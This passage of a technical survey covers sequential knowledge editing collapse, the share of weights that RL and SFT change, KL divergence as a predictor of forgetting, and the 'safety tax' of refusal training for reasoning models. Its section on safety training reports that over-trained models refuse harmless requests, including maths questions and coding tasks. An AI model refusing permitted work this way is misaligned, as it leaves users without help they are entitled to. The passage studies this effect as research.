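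Liu and colleagues observed this pattern with MEMIT on Llama-3-8B and GPT-J, but it seems to describe the edits leading up to collapse better than a whole series of edits. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured one GPT-J matrix over 10,000 MEMIT edits. Its norm rose 53-fold in the first 2,000 edits and less than fourfold in the remaining 8,000. The sum of the absolute values of its entries rose only 5.7-fold over all 10,000 edits, so a small share of the weights must account for most of the growth in norm.

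Ma, Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to poor conditioning. The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, and a high value means that small disturbances can have large effects. On Llama-2-7B, the largest singular value of the summed MEMIT updates rose from 7 after 10 edits to 23 after 100 and 935 after 200, while the smallest singular value of the edited matrix barely changed. Their theorem only gives an upper bound on the disturbance to stored facts, and a high bound does not prove that a large disturbance occurs. A low condition number also doesn't guarantee that an edit is safe, since multiplying a down-projection by −1 leaves its norm and condition number unchanged but reverses everything the matrix writes into the residual stream.

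Zhang and colleagues examined which singular directions of the weight matrices the edits damage. They rebuilt the MLP matrices of Llama-3-8B from only their strongest directions. Directions whose singular values made up 5% of the total recovered about 63% of the model's GLUE performance. They then added random changes of equal norm to different groups of directions. Changes to the strongest group caused a sharp decline in performance, while changes to the weakest did almost nothing. This is direct evidence that the norm of an update does not determine the damage.

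They also tracked the strongest directions through 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 batches. GLUE scores held for about ten batches but had collapsed by the twentieth, when the directions were almost at right angles to their original ones. This result shows only that the rotation and the collapse happen together. A matrix whose norm grows because a few singular values become very large will also have a worse condition number and different dominant directions, so the three explanations largely describe one process.

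### Remedies

The remedies restrict different parts of this process. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, who developed ENCORE, noticed that edited models assign too high a probability to their new facts. After editing with MEMIT, Llama-3-8B gave edited facts an average probability of 77%, compared with 49% for facts learned in pretraining. ENCORE stops the search for v_new as soon as the new answer is the most likely one in every context. It also penalizes the distance between the edited matrix and the original.

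To set a norm anchor, Liu and colleagues make some trial edits on the original model and measure the typical length of v_new. They then rescale every later v_new to that length. This rescaling breaks the feedback between the matrix and the values that the search finds. The method hardly affected the success of single edits, so its stability does not come from weakening them.

In MOSE, Xu, Ma and colleagues multiply W by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding an update to it. An orthogonal matrix can only rotate or reflect the outputs, so W keeps the same norm and condition number. Preserving these isn't enough to protect a model, because multiplying W by −1 also preserves them but reverses the sign of every output. MOSE therefore also penalises changes to the outputs for ordinary text, as MEMIT does.

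REVIVE, which Zhang and colleagues designed to be added to other editing methods, protects the dominant singular directions of the original matrix. It splits each update into components that connect one input direction to one output direction, and deletes those that involve a protected direction on either side. With MEMIT on GPT-J, the norm grew by 55% over 10,000 edits when REVIVE was used, compared with nearly 200-fold without it.

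*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied lifelong normalisation, a step that several recent editing methods share. For each fact, these methods calculate how the layer's output should change, subtract the average over all facts so far, and divide by the typical variation. They then compute the update from the result. This removes the component that all edits have in common, which accumulates fastest. The paper's own method, StableEdit, adds some warm-up edits to get reliable averages. Its successive updates were almost at right angles to each other and stayed limited in size, whereas AlphaEdit's updates kept growing.

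Without normalisation, StableEdit's edit success on Mistral-7B fell from 79% to 39.13%. The unedited model scored 39.14%, and its other scores also matched, so the edits had not taken effect. This shows that StableEdit needs normalisation to insert facts, but not that normalisation prevented the model from collapsing.

The next table compares the capability tests. It counts weight updates separately from facts, because some teams insert 100 facts with each update.

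| Remedy | Facts | Weight updates | Capability tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | 10,000 | 100 | MMLU and five language tasks | No noticeable loss |
| REVIVE | 10,000 | 100 | GLUE tasks | 86% of original performance |
| Norm anchors | 20,877 | 20,877 | GLUE tasks | Mostly stable, but paraphrase detection declines |
| MOSE | Up to 4,000 | Up to 4,000 | Inference, summarisation, question answering, sentiment | 96% of original performance |
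| StableEdit | 30,000 | 300 | Five GLUE tasks | Close to the original |

Several of these teams also ran longer series of edits with weaker checks. Zhang and colleagues used REVIVE to make 20,000 edits, but their main results for that run cover edit success and fluency, not GLUE. Ma, Chen and colleagues inserted 500,000 facts from one collection and two million from another, and mainly measured whether the model answered questions about those facts correctly.

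Even the capability tests in the table are fairly easy to pass. Most GLUE tasks offer only two or three labels, so, like other multiple-choice tests, they can miss serious damage. *Moir* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which MEMIT edits reduced mathematical problem-solving to zero and editing cut the share of syntactically valid programs from coding models by up to 86 percentage points. The main results for the four remedies from 2026 include no test of mathematics or programming.

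Paraphrase detection seems especially fragile. GPT-2 XL lost it early in the 2024 experiments, and it is the ability that declined with norm anchors. It also fell most in *EngramEdit* (2026), even though that method changes stored vectors for short word sequences instead of the MLP matrices. The model edited in that paper kept over 96% of its average score on six tasks after 5,000 edits.

Facts close to the edited ones fared much worse. CounterFact checks whether the model still prefers the true answer for related subjects. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. The unedited Llama-3-8B passes about 90% of these checks, while a collapsed model passes about 50% because it is equally likely to prefer either answer. After 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B passed 60% with ENCORE and 60% to 62% with REVIVE on top of AlphaEdit or MEMIT. It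 also passed 60% after 20,877 edits with norm anchors. MOSE scored higher, at 90% on its own locality test, but after only 4,000 edits. On ZsRE, a set of ordinary factual questions, norm anchors and REVIVE left the scores for unrelated questions unchanged. The remaining damage is therefore concentrated near the edits, where GLUE can't detect it.

### Is there a safe number of edits?

The published limits vary widely even for a single method and model. Using MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, Ma, Wang and colleagues found that the model had almost no ability left after 300 single edits, while Liu and colleagues found that edit quality collapsed at 400. When Zhang and colleagues inserted 100 facts at a time, GLUE scores held up through about 1,000 facts. AlphaEdit reached 4,000 single edits in one of these studies and 8,000 batched edits in another.

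Norm anchors raised the limit from 400 to 1,500 edits for MEMIT and from 4,000 to more than 21,000 for AlphaEdit. All these edits affect the same few layers, so the number of changed weights can't explain the differences. The norm can't be the whole explanation either, since MEMIT still failed at 1,500 edits with its norm under control. The edits may have continued to interfere with each other.

A developer can't rely on edit success to show when the limit is near. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports results for five combinations of model and method, mostly with their published settings. After 1,000 edits, three had fallen to chance on MMLU: AlphaEdit on a Qwen model (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.3%) and an aggressive form of LoRA on Mistral (21.3%). MEMIT on Qwen still scored 60.5%. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout,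 and the usual check on neighbouring facts didn't reveal the damage. The MEMIT runs estimated C from a smaller text sample than the published version, which may have made them more harmful, but this doesn't explain the other two failures.

The strongest evidence against a fixed limit comes from inserting all the facts at once. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that editing still works well with 10,000 facts in one batch, while the best existing sequential methods deteriorate over the same number. It also gives a sequential method that, after every step, produces exactly the same model as inserting all the facts so far in a single batch. These matrices can therefore hold 10,000 facts. Most sequential methods deteriorate earlier because they calculate each update from a model that previous updates have already distorted.

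## How many weights ordinary fine-tuning changes, and what predicts forgetting

Editing methods change a few chosen matrices, but safety fine-tuning is usually ordinary training, in which the optimiser can change any weight. How many weights change seems to depend on the kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after each training stage. Reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

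Other researchers had already found that RL preserves existing abilities better than SFT, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that this might be because RL changes fewer weights. If so, a developer could judge the risk of an update by counting the weights it changes. But the counts depend heavily on the number format and the learning rate, and later experiments found that a measure based on the model's outputs predicts forgetting better.

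### Counts for RL and SFT

The main comparison covered ten models and seven training algorithms, including RL methods such as PPO and GRPO, and methods such as DPO that do preference training on a fixed set of answers. Among the ten models was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model in which 86% of the weights were unchanged after 8,000 steps of GRPO.

The changes were spread across the layers, and nearly every matrix changed to a similar extent, except for the normalisation weights, which hardly changed. The updates averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. An update can be sparse and still have full rank, like the change to the diagonal of the 4×4 matrix in the first section. Mukherjee and colleagues did not report stable rank, so the changes may still have been mostly in a few directions.

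The researchers then repeated two training runs from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models were almost identical to the old ones, with no weight differing by more than 0.0001, and scored slightly higher (72.2% against 69.8% on competition mathematics). Developers can't use this method to restrict an update in advance, because finding the right weights required a full training run. When a run was repeated with a different random seed, only about 60% of the changed weights were the same, compared with 37% expected by chance.

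The counting rule inflated some of these figures. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001, which is too lenient for very small weights. A weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged. When they repeated the count in an appendix with a tolerance a thousand times stricter, the share of unchanged weights fell from 80.8% to 52.5% for the PPO model and from 96% to 72% for one trained with KTO, another preference method.

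In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a weight as changed if its stored value differed at all. On a newer set of models, they found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The lowest RL figures came from versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for an unusually long time on a mixture of tasks. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the lenient rule and found that the RL and SFT ranges overlap. One SFT model kept 60% of its weights unchanged, while one RL model kept only 47%.

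| Study | Smallest difference counted | Unchanged after RL or preference training | Unchanged after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Above 0.00001 | 68.5–96% | 6–15% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, appendix | Above 0.00000001 | 50–88% | Not reported |
| Zhu and colleagues | Any change in the stored value | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Above 0.00001 | 47–86% | 2–60% |

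The last two teams both counted how many weights changed in DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model trained with GRPO. One found 54% of the weights unchanged and the other found 77%. They compared the same two models, so the difference must come from how they measured change.

Even with a perfect counting rule, the comparison would not isolate the effect of RL, because the SFT models were trained at higher learning rates. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) lists learning rates for the original checkpoints of 0.000002 to 0.00002 for the SFT models, 0.000001 for the PPO model and 0.0000005 for a model trained with PRIME, another RL method. The PRIME model's own SFT stage used a rate 40 times as high as its RL stage.

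The number of weights that change also depends on the training data. When Mukherjee and colleagues applied SFT to correct answers that the model had written itself, 91% of the weights stayed unchanged. Preference training on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. They concluded that the familiarity of the data matters more than whether the method is SFT or RL.

### How bfloat16 rounding hides small changes

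Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. The gaps between neighbouring values are wider for larger numbers. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.000122, and the closest available value to 0.02 is 0.0200195. Rounding erases a change to this weight unless the change exceeds half the gap, or about 0.000061.

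| Change to the weight | Exact result | Stored result |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.00005 | 0.0200695 | 0.0200195 (unchanged) |
| Add 0.0001 | 0.0201195 | 0.0201416 |

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a change to a weight of any size disappears if it is smaller than roughly the weight divided by 256. For a weight of 0.02, the rule gives 0.000078, close to the exact threshold.

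A single step of RL training is usually much smaller than that. It moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, or a twentieth of the exact threshold. In the five models whose weights they measured, the median weight was between 0.01 and 0.018, so most weights have thresholds of a similar size. About 99% of the stored values stayed the same from one step to the next, even though about 99% of the gradients were nonzero. Nearly all the weights were therefore receiving updates, including those that Mukherjee and colleagues had described as untouched.

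The effect of many small steps depends on the training software. If it keeps the weights only in bfloat16, it discards each small step and the weight may never move. Most software instead keeps a 32-bit copy, in which small steps add up, and rounds it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. With that copy, the bfloat16 value of the weight in the example changes after 21 steps of 0.000003 in the same direction.

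Two experiments confirmed that rounding strongly affects the counts. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. Shenfeld and colleagues, whose *RL's Razor* compares forgetting after RL and SFT, repeated their training entirely in 32-bit numbers. The models performed identically, but none of the weight updates were sparse. So two training runs can have the same effect on a model's abilities even if one changes a minority of the weights and the other changes all of them.

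Switching formats can make training unstable, however. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a study of robot-control models, points out that discarding small steps acts like lowering the learning rate. It cites two RL runs that collapsed after switching to a 32-bit copy without a change in learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky also found that RL became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, which helps explain why developers use rates so low that rounding discards so many updates.

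### Why rounding is only part of the explanation

Zhu and colleagues argue that limited precision can't fully explain the pattern, because their software accumulates updates in 32 bits. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight near 0.02 needs only about 61 steps in a constant direction to cross its rounding threshold, and their training runs lasted hundreds of steps. A weight that looks unchanged at the end must therefore have received updates that mostly cancelled out. If the direction of each step were random, the typical drift after 1,000 steps would be 0.000032, about half the threshold. Rounding can hide this kind of drift, but weights that training pushes persistently in one direction still show up as changed.

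Different RL runs change some of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, pairs of runs shared 55% to 60% of the weights that either run had changed, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along certain rows and columns of the weight matrices.

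Zhu and colleagues also found that RL tends to avoid a matrix's principal directions, the ones with the largest singular values. This could matter for retention, because Zhang and colleagues' editing experiments showed that random changes to the strongest directions do far more damage than changes of equal size to weak ones. To locate the principal directions among the individual weights, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from its strongest directions alone and marked the largest entries as "principal weights". RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict. It also barely rotated the strongest directions, while SFT rotated them substantially. The RL pattern also appeared in models trained as agents and in two trained on human preferences, the kind of training closest to safety fine-tuning.

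Neither observation proves that RL avoids the principal directions. Principal weights tend to be large, and large weights have wider rounding gaps, so an update of the same size is less likely to change their stored values. When Zhu and colleagues excluded small weights from the principal set, the overlap with RL's changes fell further, but rounding would also produce that drop. A smaller update also rotates every direction less, regardless of where the update points.

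More informatively, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL while freezing part of it. Training only the half of the weights they had marked as principal gave the slowest progress and poor accuracy. Training the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the model, closely matched full training. In their tests, PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the principal directions, was no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. These results suggest that RL works poorly when it changes the principal directions. But the accuracy tests covered only mathematics, which was also the training task, so they don't show that avoiding these directions protects other abilities.

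### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict forgetting under both RL and SFT. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, they used correct answers from larger models. For RL, they gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They then measured how much performance the model had lost on six unrelated tests, including MMLU and HumanEval.

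A model can forget less simply by learning less, whichever method is used, so the researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning and forgetting. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing other abilities, most sharply in mathematics. For SFT on the chemistry questions, the trade-off was the same at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The two methods' learning rates overlapped, so step size is less likely to explain this result than it is to explain the checkpoint counts.

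Testing possible predictors of forgetting took far more training runs than was practical with a language model, so the researchers used a toy version, a three-layer network. They first trained it on two tasks, with 500 images for each. One task was to recognise items of clothing. The other was to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one, so any even digit was correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network further on the digit task alone and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot.

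This task has many equally accurate solutions, some much further from the original network than others. Suppose the original network, given a picture of a 4, assigns each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. Both updated networks in this table answer correctly 99% of the time.

| Network | "0" | Each other even digit | Each odd digit | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
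| Original | 18% | 18% | 2% | 0 |
| After SFT with "0" as the label for every even digit | 95% | 1% | 0.2% | 2.01 |
| After spreading the gain evenly | 19.8% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 0.14 |

RL tends towards the second kind of solution because it trains on answers the model already gives. If the model drops its wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, each even digit ends up at 20%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that give only correct answers, this one is closest to the starting distribution, measured by KL divergence with the new distribution as the first argument. SFT pulls the model towards the answers in its dataset, which may be far from the starting distribution.

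In the toy network, the KL divergence measured on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, meaning that the fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Runs with RL and with two different sets of SFT labels all fell on the same curve. In the language model, the R² was 0.71.

| Predictor in the toy network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first | 0.96 |
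| KL divergence, updated model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (another distance between outputs) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. The number of changed weights and the rank of the update could not predict forgetting, because every 32-bit run changed all the weights and every update had full rank. These figures don't include the ordinary Frobenius norm, and they come only from the toy network, so the evidence that output changes predict forgetting better than weight changes is much weaker for language models.

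Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the distribution of answers matters more than the training algorithm. They calculated which perfectly accurate answer distribution had the lowest KL divergence from the original network, then used it to generate SFT labels. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network caused about as little forgetting as RL itself. The choice of training answers can therefore remove SFT's disadvantage.

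### Evidence against a general rule

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but they found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, MMLU questions and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Their tests for lost abilities included two safety datasets. When Llama-3.1-8B learned Countdown, SFT reduced its average score on the other tests by 36 percentage points, while RL raised it by half a point. On a test of ordinary conversation, SFT reduced the model's win rate against GPT-4 from 41.6% to zero.

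For two smaller models, they also estimated the KL divergence on the new task from 100 examples. The table gives the average drop in score on other tests in percentage points, with the KL divergence in brackets.

| Model and new task | SFT on the model's own answers | SFT on a larger model's answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 6.9 (52) | 26.2 (61) | 1.6 (3) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39) | 28.9 (48) | 0.3 (4) |
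| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 25.3 (797) | 24.2 (1,255) | −0.6 (71) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (25) | 6.2 (48) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3) | 11.9 (9) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896) | 29.5 (847) | 0.9 (35) |

Over all 18 results, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a straight line, far below 0.71. Within each task, the correlation was higher, at 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Much of the gap comes from combining the tasks, because divergences are so much larger on Countdown. Llama lost nothing when it learned Countdown at a divergence of 71, but lost 26 points at 61 when it learned to follow instructions. A limit on KL divergence that is safe for one task may be far too loose for another.

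Even within a task, the correlation mostly reflects the difference between RL and SFT, and it does little to predict which of two SFT runs will forget more. In four of the six rows, the SFT run with the higher divergence forgot less.

Later tests of whether KL divergence predicts forgetting have also produced mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that forgetting rose moderately with KL divergence on one dataset but often fell as KL divergence rose on another. The paper had only six results for each model and test. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO with a method that makes random changes to the weights and keeps those that help. KL divergence tracked forgetting under the random method but not under GRPO, where old abilities stayed stable over a wide range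 of divergences. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) adds that forgetting depends on the model's capacity, the size of the dataset and the learning rates in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

A low KL divergence can also mean that the model has learned very little. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) trained a Qwen model on Korean text with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs. The penalty cut forgetting by 96% but cut learning by at least 95%. A penalty on how far the weights moved did better in this case, cutting forgetting by 64% and learning by 15%. The training used no older text, so the KL penalty presumably applied to the Korean text and opposed the changes that training was meant to make. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, by contrast, a KL penalty on text like the original training data reduced forgetting more than training on that text again.

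The source of the training answers may predict forgetting more reliably than the divergence does. Chen and colleagues found that removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting in most cases, and that a simpler RL algorithm caused about as little forgetting. The important factor was training on answers from the current version of the model. SFT on answers written by the original model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it.

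This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that changing few weights protects a model. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged in the experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, yet the smaller Llama model lost 35 points after training on MMLU with the same method. This is not a direct refutation, because the models and learning rates differed and nobody counted the changed weights in the runs with so much forgetting.

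### Using the count to plan a safety update

Counting changed weights is useful for checking which parts of a model were updated. A bit-for-bit comparison can confirm that frozen layers stayed frozen or that known super weights kept their values. The count also determines how much data is needed to distribute the update. Miahi and Belilovsky reduced that amount more than a hundredfold by sending only the values that had changed since the previous step.

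The number of weights changed does not measure the risk of forgetting. It may be high only because the developer trained in 32-bit numbers, or low because the learning rate was low or the counting rule ignored small changes. It also doesn't reflect how large the changes are. Counts are comparable only between updates that start from the same model and use the same number format and counting rule, and even then they don't show which abilities have suffered.

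KL divergence is more informative, but it has to be interpreted differently for a safety update, because a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests is supposed to change its outputs on them a lot. If it used to comply 99% of the time and now refuses 99% of the time, that change alone gives a divergence of 4.5. A developer could compare candidate updates that reach the same refusal rate by measuring their divergence on ordinary requests, where the answers should stay the same. Those measurements can reveal an unexpected shift, but the developer would still have to test reasoning, coding and other important abilities directly.

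## Safety training of reasoning models: all weights or a rank-one update

Some of the largest losses from safety training appear on reasoning tests. Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers usually make them by training a chat model further on mathematics, science and code, which tends to weaken its learned refusals. A final round of safety training can restore the refusals, but it can also destroy much of the new reasoning ability. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Safety Tax* and gave it that name.

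Later experiments avoided most of the loss by limiting the safety update to rank 1. Others still trained every weight but avoided much of the loss by changing the answers in the training data. The number of weights and directions in the update is therefore only one possible cause of the loss.

### The size of the safety tax

Huang and colleagues took three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1, LIMO and a model that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its larger R1. All three started from the same Qwen chat model. The researchers trained every weight by SFT, making five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers.

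The study compared two sets of safety training answers. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, a larger DeepSeek model wrote long reasoning specific to each question. A classifier counted the harmful answers each model gave to 1,000 new harmful questions. The reasoning tests were AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options) and MATH-500 (a sample of 500 MATH problems). The table gives the results for s1.1.

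| Model | Harmful answers | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| Reasoning model | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left s1.1 worse at reasoning than the original chat model. It also lowered the GPQA scores of the other two models by about 15 points each.

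SafeChain's effects varied more between models. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost 8 points and became no safer, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because SafeChain's answers resemble its own.

### LoRA against full training

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used DirectRefusal to train three smaller models that DeepSeek had also trained on R1's answers. Two were Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the third was a Llama model with 8 billion. Full training ran for five passes over the data, while LoRA ran for ten, with rank 1 on every MLP matrix.

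The researchers measured safety mainly on StrongREJECT, a set of requests that a model should refuse, and capability on AIME, GPQA and two coding tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. On all three models, LoRA made refusals about as reliable as full training did and kept reasoning close to its original level. The 14B model scored slightly lower on the coding tests and the 8B model slightly lower on AIME, while the 7B model's reasoning scores improved slightly.

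Xue and Mirzasoleiman plotted the results after each pass through the training data, so the comparison covers a range of training lengths. But they used only one learning rate, 0.00005, for both methods, and a lower rate might have reduced the capability loss from training all the weights.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, found a similar advantage for LoRA in three ordinary chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 4,000 jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's refusals) paired with safe answers. In one version of full training, they added 12,000 ordinary instructions to protect other abilities. These are the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

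| Training | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% | 68.6% |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% | 66.3% |
| All weights, safety and ordinary data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% | 64.6% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% | 68.4% |

Ordinary data protected MMLU but undid most of the safety gain. LoRA kept both without any ordinary data.

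### Lost ability or refusal?

A model that had only forgotten the facts would still score about 25% on MMLU by guessing, so the model that scored 9.3% must often have failed to choose an option. Mou and colleagues read some of the answers and found that such models frequently refused harmless requests. When they used preference training on all weights instead of SFT, MMLU fell to 11.8% while MATH-500 stayed at 45.8%, which is hard to explain as a general loss of knowledge.

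Xue and Mirzasoleiman saw the same behaviour in coding tests. Some test software supplies the first line of the answer, such as one announcing a Python script. They removed this line because it made fully trained models write code that they would otherwise often have refused to write. If a model can still write the program when given that line, it has kept the skill.

Part of the safety tax is therefore over-refusal. A refused mathematics problem is still a failure for the user, but training on harmless requests with helpful answers might correct this without the model having to relearn mathematics. The accuracy figures above don't separate refusals from mathematical errors, so it is unknown how much of the tax is over-refusal.

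### Why LoRA interferes less

LoRA preserved abilities even though it did not make a smaller change than full training. Mou and colleagues found that its updates had a larger Frobenius norm in most layers. But they mostly affected the inputs they were meant for, shifting the model's activations more than full training did on jailbreak prompts and less on harmless ones.

Their explanation is geometric. They compared the strongest input directions of each update with those of the original matrix, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction). The highest similarities were usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, and the largest among many thousands of random pairs would be around 0.06. LoRA's update was therefore about as unrelated to the matrix's main directions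 as a random update would be.

This does not guarantee that LoRA leaves other abilities alone, because the side effects depend on how much ordinary activations overlap with the update, not on the directions of the original matrix. The small activation shifts on harmless prompts are better evidence that this overlap is small. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tried to reduce the LoRA update's overlap with the original matrix. Penalizing that overlap during training barely changed the results, and removing it afterwards brought modest gains on some tests and a slight loss on one.

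### Rank, matrix and layer

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then looked for the smallest update to the 14B model that still worked. They trained each configuration for ten passes and compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning that each one reached.

Rank 1 gave the best results on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. Adding LoRA to the attention matrices made little difference. Within the MLP, updating only the up-projections worked about as well as updating all three matrices, and better on the coding tests. Updating only the gate projections or only the down-projections worked worse.

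They next limited the up-projection updates to 16 of the model's 48 layers. Updating layers 17 to 32 matched updating all 48 on AIME and GPQA and was slightly worse on coding, while updating layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40 did noticeably worse. Studies of activations also place the directions most closely tied to refusal in the middle layers. Layers 17 to 32 and 25 to 40 have eight layers in common, so the difference between their results must come from updating layers 17 to 24 instead of 33 to 40.

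Xue and Mirzasoleiman leave open why the up-projection works best, but the formula for the MLP shows what a rank-one change to it does. The change is a column b multiplied by a row aᵀ. For a token vector x, the output of the up-projection at neuron i changes by

b_i · (a · x).

The update has no effect when x has no component along a, but when that component is large, it can change thousands of neurons at once, with each change multiplied by the neuron's gate. A harmful request could therefore trigger a large change while a geometry problem triggers almost none. A rank-one change to the down-projection can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, as a ROME edit does.

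The runs that Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared at different ranks may also have differed in the scale of the update. LoRA multiplies the product of its two thin matrices by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant that they set to 16. If they kept α at 16 throughout, this multiplier fell from 16 at rank 1 to 1 at rank 16. Mou and colleagues found that rank had only a slight effect, and in a different direction, with very low ranks reducing capability somewhat more and very high ranks weakening the safety gain. Rank 1 was enough in one set-up, but it may not be the best choice in general.

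### Trained parameters and changed weights

Each up-projection matrix in the 14B model is 13,824 × 5,120, so it has 70,778,880 weights. Rank-one LoRA trains one number for each row and one for each column, or 18,944 per matrix. Across 16 layers, it trains 303,104 numbers, whose products can change 1,132,462,080 weights.

| Update to the 14B model | Trained parameters | Weights it can change | Share of the model |
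|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 14.77 billion | 14.77 billion | 100% |
| Rank 1, all MLP matrices | 2,727,936 | 10.19 billion | 69% |
| Rank 1, all 48 up-projections | 909,312 | 3.40 billion | 23% |
| Rank 1, up-projections of layers 17–32 | 303,104 | 1.13 billion | 7.7% |

The narrowest update trains a number of parameters equal to 0.002% of the model's parameter count but can change 7.7% of its weights, more than 3,700 times as many. The main LoRA experiments used rank 1 on all MLP matrices, which can change 69% of the weights, and reasoning still declined very little. Something other than a low share of changed weights therefore protected reasoning.

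The updates differed more clearly in their number of directions. With full training, the changes to most layers of the 14B model had a stable rank between about 40 and 100, compared with exactly 1 for rank-one LoRA. Xue and Mirzasoleiman call the stable rank under full training high, and suspect that the extra directions disturb reasoning. It is high for a behaviour that one direction can control, but low for a matrix of this shape. Random noise in an up-projection would have a stable rank of about 1,980. A more direct test of their explanation would be to keep only the strongest direction of a fully trained update and check whether the model stays safe and regains its reasoning ability.

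### A bound on the loss from excess rank

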